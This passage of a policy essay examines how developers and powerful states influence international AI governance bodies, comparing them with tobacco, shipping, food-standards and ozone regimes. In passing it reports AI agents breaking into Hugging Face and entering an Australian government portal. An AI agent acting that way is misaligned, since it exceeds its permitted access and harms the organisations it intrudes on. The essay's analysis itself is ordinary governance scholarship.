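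Like the proposal, the UN Panel has individual experts and no power to regulate, but its mandate is much broader. Ian Bremmer, another of the seven authors, sat on the High-level Advisory Body that recommended creating it. This does not show that the proposal shaped the Panel, since many people had suggested an IPCC for AI and such an obvious idea would probably have reached the UN without him.

OpenAI called in May and September 2026 for an international body led by the United States and built on the national safety institutes. The institutes can test models themselves, so such a body would rely less on developers' word than the UN Panel does. But OpenAI's home government would lead it, and countries without a safety institute would have little part in it. If OpenAI preferred this body because it expected gentler treatment, that would be forum shopping, but it might equally have preferred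 it because the institutes' staff know how to test models.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security shows what developers will sign alongside governments. Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim seems overstated, since companies had already made promises at the Seoul summit in 2024.

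By 10 November, six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations had signed the Call, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list, nor was any Chinese developer. The Call remains open, so these numbers may grow.

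Developers promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build ways to shut the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty. The signatories will put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository. How well these commitments check developers depends largely on who decides which results are sensitive and which experts are qualified. The French presidency's statement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

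Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI had signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The one-page accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and asks an independent committee of its own board to oversee the rest.

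Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves, and governments may later turn these into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Letting the companies develop the standards is the kind of agenda-setting that the experts in Wei and colleagues' study described, except that here the government has invited it.

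| | 2023 panel proposal | Paris Call | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the models | An international panel of experts | Qualified independent experts | The company's own team and an outside auditor |
| Who sees the results | Policymakers and the public, except for trade secrets | The public, if the results are not sensitive | A committee of the company's board |
| Who develops the standards | The panel | Governments, developers and researchers | The companies |

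The outside auditor is still an improvement on a developer that assesses itself. But an auditor whom the company can replace has the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator who hopes to be invited back, and a critical report to the board may never reach anyone else. A consultative body could ask the six companies to name their auditors and publish the findings, but the accord would not oblige them to agree.

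### Reasons to let developers in

Developers do not act as a single group. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the White House accord and, by 10 November, the Paris Call. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Microsoft then signed the Paris Call. Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and it had also refused the EU code that its main competitors accepted. A body that consults all of them will at least hear several versions of what the industry wants.

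Some developers also offer to do more than governments ask. Before Australia had a legal duty to report incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic told the country they would welcome one, and their promises in Paris go further than what the US government asked of them in September. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues explained this kind of behaviour in several ways. Some companies may really care about public safety, while others may want to embarrass a competitor or turn their existing practice into law so that rivals have to spend as much as they do.

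Stigler would have expected the last of these, and an example shows when it is plausible. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year. The rule would raise costs by 2% for a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, and double them for one that spends $20 million. It would barely affect competition between large companies, but it could drive the small one out of business. A large company that expected to gain more than $20 million a year from the small company's customers would profit from supporting the rule.

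One expert made part of this point, saying that barriers to entry are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Companies using AI policy to limit competition came up in only three of the interviews, and most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak. The lobbying over the AI Act also supports that worry. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would ask for a low threshold, so that the strictest duties covered many models, but the experts recalled companies asking for a higher one. If a large developer supports strict rules, a body can ask whether the developer would still support them with an exemption for small companies. A refusal would not prove bad faith, since a small company can also build something dangerous, but the developer's reasons would be worth hearing.

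A body that excluded developers would still include people with a stake in its advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the health industry, and that these groups could also capture a central regulator. The argument applies equally to advisory bodies. A panel on AI in medicine that heard only from doctors, for example, might be too strict about software that competes with them.

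The best reason to involve developers is that advice has no effect unless somebody follows it. A developer that helped write a commitment and signed it publicly is more likely to keep it than one that reads about it in a UN report. The EU code got most leading Western developers to accept outside evaluation, which no purely advisory text had done in such detail.

But when a body needs signatures, any developer can threaten to refuse unless the text changes. The strength of that threat depends on what happens to a company that doesn't sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, so its refusal gained it little and gave the drafters little reason to give way. A company that stays out of the Paris Call or the White House accord faces some criticism but no legal duty, so the drafters of such texts have to offer terms that the companies already like.

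## How powerful states can bend or bypass a body

A developer that wants to change a body's advice has to influence its members, evidence or drafts. A powerful state can also limit the body's mandate, withhold funding or move the subject to another forum.

### Six means of control

| Means | How a state uses it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the mandate | Keeps a subject out of the founding text | Other states must accept the text |
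| Blocking consensus | Objects until a sentence disappears | Fails if members can vote |
| Placing staff | Lends officials or hosts the secretariat | Rules on recruitment |
| Earmarking money | Pays only for the work it wants | Other donors, a general budget |
| Staying away | Withholds its experts, data and prestige | It loses its say in the result |
| Forum shopping | Moves the issue to a body that suits it | Other states must follow |

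Narrowing the mandate often takes the least effort of these, because a state does not have to keep fighting over a subject that the body may not discuss. Poorer countries also worry about what goes into a mandate. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told Goldberg that some developing countries pushed back against AI safety because they suspected that richer countries would use it to keep a powerful technology from them. Dwan thinks that agreement on safety has grown quickly since then.

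A government can use earmarked money to change which topics a body covers, even if the body's experts remain free to write what they want. Suppose a panel has enough general funds for two briefs a year, and a government offers to pay for three more on AI and economic growth. If the panel accepts, most of its briefs will be about growth.

A state can also cut its payments. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its compulsory dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. There is no such penalty for withholding voluntary contributions, which the UN Panel depends on for whatever the UN's "existing resources" don't cover. Those resources have shrunk because the United States has sharply cut its UN funding and left several agencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

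Some bodies will end unless governments act to keep them, so a state that wants to end one does not have to propose abolishing it. The Global Dialogue, for example, has a mandate for only one more meeting, according to participants in a discussion summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### Stone's bargain

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone tried to explain why weaker states put up with such behaviour. He argued that international organisations run on both formal rules and informal practices. The formal rules, such as voting shares and procedures, govern ordinary business and give smaller members a real say. The informal practices, such as private calls to the management, let a leading state take control when its important interests are at stake. In his account, the other members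 accept this because the leading state has the best alternatives outside the organisation, and the organisation would be worth much less without that state.

Stone's main case was the International Monetary Fund. The United States has about a sixth of the votes there, and the Fund's staff normally set the conditions for loans. But when a country important to the United States was in serious trouble, US officials could intervene to get it easier terms.

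An example with invented numbers shows when the bargain holds. Suppose a body settles ten questions a year. If the leading state is a member, the other members gain 2 from each ordinary decision and lose 5 each time the leading state overrides them. If it leaves, they gain only 0.5 from each decision, or 5 a year.

| Overrides per year | Value to the others if the leading state stays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
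| 1 | 9 × 2 − 5 = 13 |
| 2 | 8 × 2 − 10 = 6 |
| 3 | 7 × 2 − 15 = −1 |

The other states will tolerate two overrides a year but not three, so the leading state has to save them for the questions it cares about most. Stone likewise thought that a state that intervened too often would damage the organisation it wanted to use.

A consultative body's advice binds nobody, so a leading state has less need to control the body and loses little by leaving it.

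### The vote on the UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The United States could have asked for a vote. At the same meeting, it requested one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

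Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her worry has some basis, since governments may turn the Panel's findings into rules.

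Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's summary gives no reason for either decision. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee. Ukraine's delegate said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and a management post at a leading state-owned bank.

US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to Inquirer. The Assembly could decide by majority, so an objection that would have blocked a consensus text did not change the result.

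Some of the Panel's supporters tried to influence it as well. China's delegate urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which could change what the Panel studies. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. That would make it easier for outsiders to see who had influenced a report.

The vote does not fit Stone's theory well. A state with informal control would have little reason to object in public and lose by 115 votes. Perhaps the United States did not think advice was worth controlling. It also had little to offer, since the Panel consists of individual experts, two of whom are American anyway. But the United States has not withdrawn completely. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth at the Global Dialogue in July. Informal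 influence might also leave no public record.

### Who left out military AI?

The founding resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, governments discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Security Council had discussed military uses the day before.

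It is unclear who asked for the restriction to non-military AI. The UN's summary of the August 2025 meeting mentions no state that demanded it or objected to it. Similar wording was already common, and the United States and Russia have both accepted this limit, though they disagree about most of AI governance. The United States led negotiations in 2024 on an AI resolution that covered only non-military systems, and Russia excluded military uses from its own draft in 2026.

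They may simply have wanted to avoid duplicating the talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But those talks are slow. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit in November, governments agreed only to extend them until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung.

The two leading AI powers have meanwhile discussed the subject with each other. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the Chinese account quoted there, which is vaguer, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention the military.

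### Autumn 2026: a choice of venues

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and could set the agenda freely. It cut 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Before technology ministers met in North Carolina in early September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

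The ministers unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US text that advises governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, work closely with companies on vetting new technologies and take account of the costs of delay. China and Russia also agreed to it, according to Business Standard. Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended the meeting and supported its approach.

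Getting China, Russia and the EU to endorse an American text was a diplomatic success, but they gave up little by endorsing it. Australia, a G20 member, was planning an AI regulator by November anyway.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway released a very different text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It called for mandatory testing and for companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also proposed an international institution that would set standards and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

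The original list has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. The states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November the list had grown to 32 states plus the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which does not name the new states.

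Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU therefore supported both texts within a month. All five belong to the G20, whose ministers had just advised against new regulators. The two positions are compatible on a narrow reading, since a body can set standards without regulating. But the overlap also shows how easily a government can sign a text that commits it to nothing.

The day after the call appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Later that week, he and Xi agreed on the US–China dialogue. Washington named the dialogue after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while a Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* calls it the AI dialogue.

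Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the United States and China will warn each other promptly about serious incidents and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do, they will share information that no consultative body can get. Other countries would not necessarily benefit. For example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June, and a channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no right to hear about such an incident.

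The UN and Barbados held their summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres called on governments to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He described the Bridgetown appeal more modestly, as a call "to begin discussions" on such a framework (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

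Guterres wanted comparable assessments, common terms and a way to share lessons from serious incidents, rather than a single set of rules for every country (WAM, 2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Even so, Berliner Zeitung reported no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to work to meet the one-year deadline.

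Russia took a draft on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In the draft, Russia opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and called for broader access for developing countries. CNews, a Russian technology site, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Abstentions don't count in such votes, so the draft passed with the support of fewer than half of the 178 states taking part.

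| Venue | Convener | What the venue allowed the convener to do | What the convener did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 ministers' meeting | United States | Set the agenda and propose the text | A binding promise |
| Call for control | Finland and Norway | Ask for verification without negotiating with opponents | The United States and China |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments | Exclude everyone else and keep information private | An agreed name |
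| Bridgetown summit | UN and Barbados | Issue an appeal that nobody could block | Firm money or pledges from the leading powers |
| Second Committee | Russia | Win by a simple majority | Western support |

None of this proves that a state captured a body. Every government seeks a favourable venue, and Finland and Norway did so as openly as the United States. But forum shopping weakens a consultative body's advice even if the advice is good. A government that dislikes a finding from the UN Panel, for example, can now quote the Carolina Principles in reply.

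As of the end of November, Trump was due to host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Qazinform's *U.S. puts economic growth at center of G20 talks* (2026), and the leaders were due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. The host also has power over who is invited. The United States had not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who usually attend, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026).

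The full General Assembly is also due to consider Russia's draft in December. The same 193 states sit in the committee and the Assembly, so the draft will probably pass unless many of the 42 that abstained vote against it. Neither decision would create a legal duty for developers.

### When governments speak for companies

A government with large AI companies has reasons to defend them, such as jobs, tax revenue and military strength. The US government also wants other countries to adopt American technology because American standards will spread with it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On this view, American companies' foreign sales also serve US foreign policy. Business Standard reports that the US government has used tariffs to press the EU to ease digital rules that the biggest American technology companies oppose.

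Company influence is harder to detect when it comes through a government. An expert on the UN Panel who works for a developer has to declare it, but a diplomat who repeats that developer's position doesn't have to say where it came from. Consultative bodies could ask governments to list the companies they consulted before submitting comments. Some would refuse, but even an incomplete list would show how often a national position had come from a company.

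The interests of governments and companies can also suddenly conflict. This happened in June 2026, when a US directive on foreign access led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Business Standard interprets the restriction as a sign that Washington does not want its adversaries to get models capable of powerful cyberattacks. But the order also affected close allies in Europe and, indirectly, American customers.

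Nvidia is in a similar position. At an event in North Carolina, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed the government's light approach to regulation, while the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated that he saw no reason to ease the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The government also makes demands as a customer. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

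Company leaders sometimes ask international bodies for more than their own government will accept. At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman called for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

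The executives may have meant what they said, or they may have said it knowing that the US government would block anything too demanding. A body can test this by asking both companies for something that needs no government's consent, such as publishing the results of one agreed test for each new model. OpenAI has also proposed an international body led by the United States, which suggests that it cares who would write the standards.

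Open disagreements between Beijing and Chinese developers are rarer, so outsiders have less chance of learning what the companies would say on their own.

### Is a body without the leading powers useless?

One argument against a body that includes neither the US nor China is that it would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The UN Panel's preliminary report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, puts the US share at about 75% and China's at about 15%. The body's members could not order a test of an unreleased American model or stop a Chinese training run, and they might not know that either existed.

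Its defenders answer that such a body can still establish norms. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports their case, since the trade in mines almost disappeared even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But norms can weaken when following them seems risky. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they were worried about Russia. A norm against releasing untested AI models would face similar pressure if governments thought they were falling behind a rival. Violations could also be harder to detect, because inspectors can find a mine in the ground, but a developer's unreported training run may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

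Capacity-building depends less on the leading powers' agreement. Gill cited figures from the World Development Report 2026 showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A consultative body could help train more teams, and governments could test released models in their own languages without asking developers for secrets. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN Panel, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so these tests could find problems that developers have missed.

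Money and hardware are hard to find. Guterres has proposed a global fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants suggested neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and the US government already decides which countries may buy them, so it could affect this plan from outside the body.

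Control of market access might have the greatest effect on developers. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make the right to switch off an AI system a condition of buying it.

A small country has little bargaining power on its own. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $50 million a year in each of 40 countries, and passing a safety test costs it $200 million a year. If one country alone demanded the test, the developer would leave that country. If all 40 demanded the same test and accepted the same result, the developer would comply, because leaving would cost it $2 billion a year. But if each country required its own $200 million test, the developer would leave them all. A consultative body could write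 one test for all 40 to adopt, even though it has no power to close a market itself.

This strategy also has limits. The developer's home government could threaten tariffs against the 40 countries, and some might drop the requirement. A country that has built its hospitals or banks around a model may be unable to refuse the next version. The June directive showed that a foreign government can also cut off a model such countries rely on, regardless of their own rules.

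A body without the United States and China can therefore still be useful, at least for models that companies want to sell abroad. It is much less useful for models that developers are still training or use only internally, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no foreign customer can refuse to buy them. For these models, a body needs the cooperation of the developer or its home government, and neither has to give it.

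## What other fields have done about regulated industries at the table

Governments dealt with powerful industries in international bodies long before frontier AI. They try to keep tobacco companies out of policymaking, let shipping company representatives sit among the diplomats, and give employers a vote on labour standards.

| Arrangement | Field | What the industry may do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Tobacco | Supply information that governments require |
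| Seats in national delegations | Shipping, food standards | Advise a government, and sometimes speak for it |
| Seats on a technical panel | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Assess evidence alongside other experts |
| Balanced representation | Labour | Vote alongside governments and workers |
| Screening | Health | Take part or give money if it passes a review |

### Tobacco: keeping the industry out

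Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Governments wanted this rule because companies' internal documents had shown how the industry worked against them. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* quotes a finding that tobacco companies had long acted with the "express intention" of undermining governments and WHO.

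The 2008 guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. They recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They also recommend that no tobacco company employee sit on a government advisory group or join a national delegation to the treaty's conferences, and that governments refuse any voluntary code the industry offers as a substitute for law.

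But the guidelines do advise governments to require regular reports from the companies on production, marketing, revenue and lobbying, with penalties for false information. The companies would still have no part in deciding what governments do with that information.

Most governments do little of this. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the laws and reports of 155 countries with 24 of the guidelines' recommendations. On average, a country had acted on 16% of them, or about four, even with partial measures given full credit. Many of those measures were general conflict-of-interest laws unrelated to the treaty. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study relied on documents and few governments answered the researchers' emails.

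Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, explain why Article 5.3 seems obvious to health officials but is hard for other ministries to follow. Trade and agriculture ministries usually consult business and promote investment, but the article requires them to avoid the tobacco industry. Officials widely accept the principle of a conflict of interest, the paper finds, but the rules for acting on it lag behind. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 Indian states that had adopted policies under the article and still describe its implementation as "far from desired".

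Progress since then has been uneven. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*, a campaigners' survey of 100 countries, found that only nine had written Article 5.3 into their national tobacco laws. Of the 90 countries also scored in 2023, 46 had worse scores and 34 had better ones, according to the group's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate*.

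Keeping company employees off delegations seems to be one of the easier rules to follow. Most of the seven Southeast Asian governments in one study did so (Assunta and Dorotheo, *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, 2015). But a company can still find a sympathetic delegate who has never worked for it. Before the treaty's conference in November 2025, its secretariat passed on campaigners' warnings that companies were trying to influence who sat on delegations (Observador, *OMS alerta contra "estratégia deliberada" da indústria para minar controlo do tabaco*, 2025). At the conference, a delegate from an EU country said that many delegations repeated the same arguments, "sometimes word for word" (Swissinfo, *La lotta mondiale contro il tabacco è ostacolata dalle ingerenze dell'industria*). A campaigner called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control" (Tobacco Reporter, *HPW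 Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions*, 2025). Governments failed to agree on two items, about nicotine addiction and the industry's health claims, and postponed them to 2027.

Tobacco companies have also turned to politicians outside the health ministries. Members of the European Parliament declared 431 meetings with the industry between July 2024 and September 2026, compared with just over 100 in the previous five-year term, according to The Leader's *Europe cannot let Big Tobacco shape its next generation of tobacco laws* (2026). Some of the increase may be due to better reporting, since the Parliament only began requiring all its members to declare meetings in 2023.

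The tobacco industry says that excluding it does not reduce smoking. In Tobacco Reporter's *GTNF Keynote Challenges Tobacco Control's Approach* (2026), Benjamin Dessart of the tobacco supplier Universal Corporation compared 48 European countries and found that how fully they had implemented the treaty accounted for only 2% of the variation in how much tobacco use had changed. This is weak evidence because he measured the whole treaty, not Article 5.3, and with 48 countries he could expect to detect a link only if implementation accounted for roughly 16% of the variation or more. He also praised the United States, which never joined the treaty and consults the industry, although his own figures show that tobacco use fell by 23.4% there between 2000 and 2025, less than in any of the four treaty members he compared it with.

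A better objection is that officials may ignore good evidence because of who supplied it. In Tobacco Reporter's *CAPHRA Says FCTC's Campaign Ignores THR Facts* (2026), an advocacy group for alternatives to smoking says the treaty "isolates itself from science" in this way. As a compromise, Finland and Ireland let the industry submit written comments like anyone else but do not negotiate with it. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy* reports that some of these comments have improved how a policy works in practice.

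Frontier AI meets few of the conditions that justify excluding an industry. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, while AI models have many harmless uses. Governments can study smoking without tobacco companies' help, but they can't study an unreleased model without its developer's. A ban on voluntary arrangements with developers would also have ruled out the Paris Call and the White House accord. The tobacco guidelines' rule that state-owned companies be treated like any others would transfer easily, and it would matter on the UN Panel, which includes a manager at Russia's state-owned Sberbank.

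### Shipping and food: industry inside the delegation

Governments today use the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to adopt binding rules for shipping, but until 1982 it was called the Inter-Governmental Maritime *Consultative* Organization. Each government chooses its own delegation, and no rule gives companies seats in the meetings. Governments have long relied on shipowners and engineers for technical advice.

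In *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, Psaraftis and Kontovas examined the participant list of the April 2018 meeting that adopted the first strategy for cutting ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The table includes only their examples of industry staff in national delegations, so the true numbers may be higher.

| Delegation | Total members | Industry staff among them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 45 | 7 from the shipowners' association |
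| Denmark | 24 | 4 from the shipping company Maersk, 2 from the shipowners' association |
| South Korea | 24 | 5 from a company that certifies ships |
| Brazil | 21 | 5 from the mining company Vale |
| Greece | 10 | 4 from the shipowners' union |

Shipowners' associations sent another 47 people as observers. A company can also have people in several delegations at once. The ship-certification company DNV GL had four people with Germany, four with Norway and two with an industry association. Governments may let such advisers speak for them. The list sometimes omits a person's employer, as with one Lloyd's Register employee who appeared only as a manager at a professional association.

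These practices have continued. Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks* reports that Switzerland's only representative at closed talks in June 2023 was a vice-president of the Mediterranean Shipping Company. It counted ten oil and gas lobbyists and more than 50 shipping employees on the attendee list, as well as 44 climate campaigners.

It is much harder to establish whether these people changed the outcome. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO*, a campaigning report from 2017, found business interests in 31% of national delegations at one meeting and blamed trade associations for stalling climate rules. Psaraftis and Kontovas agree that the rules on representation are too loose, but they found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow progress. They also criticise InfluenceMap for giving low scores to anyone who doubted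 a measure, even on safety grounds. They base their own conclusions largely on experience inside the IMO and call them conjectures.

It is hard to tell whether industry delegates change a country's position. Brazil brought Vale to the 2023 talks and strongly opposed a tax on shipping emissions, which would have made Vale's exports to China more expensive. But any Brazilian government might have opposed a tax on long voyages, even without Vale in its delegation. The Marshall Islands has campaigned for strict climate targets, although a private American company runs its ship registry and helps to represent it at the IMO.

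The clearest recent setback came from governments. In April 2025 they approved a plan to price ships' emissions by a vote instead of the usual consensus. Tanker owners complained in Riviera's *MEPC 83 outcomes on greenhouse gas, plastic and URN* that governments had shut them out of much of the discussion and risked writing technically flawed rules. The United States then threatened countries that supported the plan with tariffs and other penalties. In October 2025 governments voted by roll call to postpone the decision for a year, according to a meeting summary by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. Seven shipping associations later stressed the "vital importance" of agreeing on a way forward in BIMCO's *Industry united in support of IMO as its global regulator* (2026). They did not say which way forward they wanted, but by then many shipowners preferred a single set of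 global rules to delay.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963 to write food standards, has a similar arrangement. During its work on guidelines for front-of-package nutrition labels, industry staff made up about 16% of national delegates and 84% of observers. During its review of a standard for baby foods, 81% of the delegations that attended most regularly included people from the private sector. These figures cast doubt on InfluenceMap's suggestion that the IMO is the only UN agency with so much corporate representation.

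Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex* says that observers only offer views and that government delegations decide. That is true of observers, but it doesn't address company staff inside the delegations. Some governments have rules for them. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries lets industry and consumer groups join as advisers, and requires everyone in the delegation to act in good faith and promote New Zealand's interests. But in a country that exports a lot of food, the national interest may be close to the industry's. The counts show who had the opportunity to influence a standard, but neither set of figures shows that a company's presence changed the wording.

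Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995 countries have been able to use them as a benchmark in trade disputes. Advice on AI could gain legal force in the same way, long after it was written, when few people may remember who was in the delegation.

This arrangement could easily spread to AI because it needs nobody's permission. A small country without its own experts might accept a developer's offer to send an engineer to the Global Dialogue, just as Switzerland relied on a shipping executive. Organisers could reduce the harm by publishing who really employs each delegate and who paid for their trip, and by limiting each company to one delegation.

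### The ozone panel: when industry knowledge helps

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires governments to review the limits at least every four years, after convening panels of experts, according to a UN history of the panels. One of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises governments on which uses can do without a chemical, how soon and at what cost, but it cannot set the limits.

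Many experts on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels have worked for companies that make or use ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments needed them because the people who cleaned circuit boards or designed refrigerators knew best whether a substitute would work. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives these panels much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out. Besides reporting on progress, their members solved technical problems together and took the solutions back to their companies.

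Several conditions made the companies' knowledge trustworthy. Governments had already decided to cut the chemicals, so the panel could concentrate on how. The questions were also narrow enough for others to check the answers. If a chemical producer claimed that nothing else could clean a circuit board, an electronics company could try another solvent and prove the claim wrong. Electronics companies had no particular loyalty to CFCs and could save money by finding something better.

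Some producers also stood to gain from strict limits. Suppose a company sells 100 million kilograms of an old chemical a year at a profit of $1 per kilogram. It has patented a substitute that would earn $3 per kilogram, but customers won't switch because it costs more. If governments ban the old chemical and half the customers buy the substitute, the company's profit rises from $100 million to $150 million. The company then has a good reason to tell the panel that a ban is feasible. It also wants the ban to cover every country, because competitors could otherwise keep selling the cheaper chemical.

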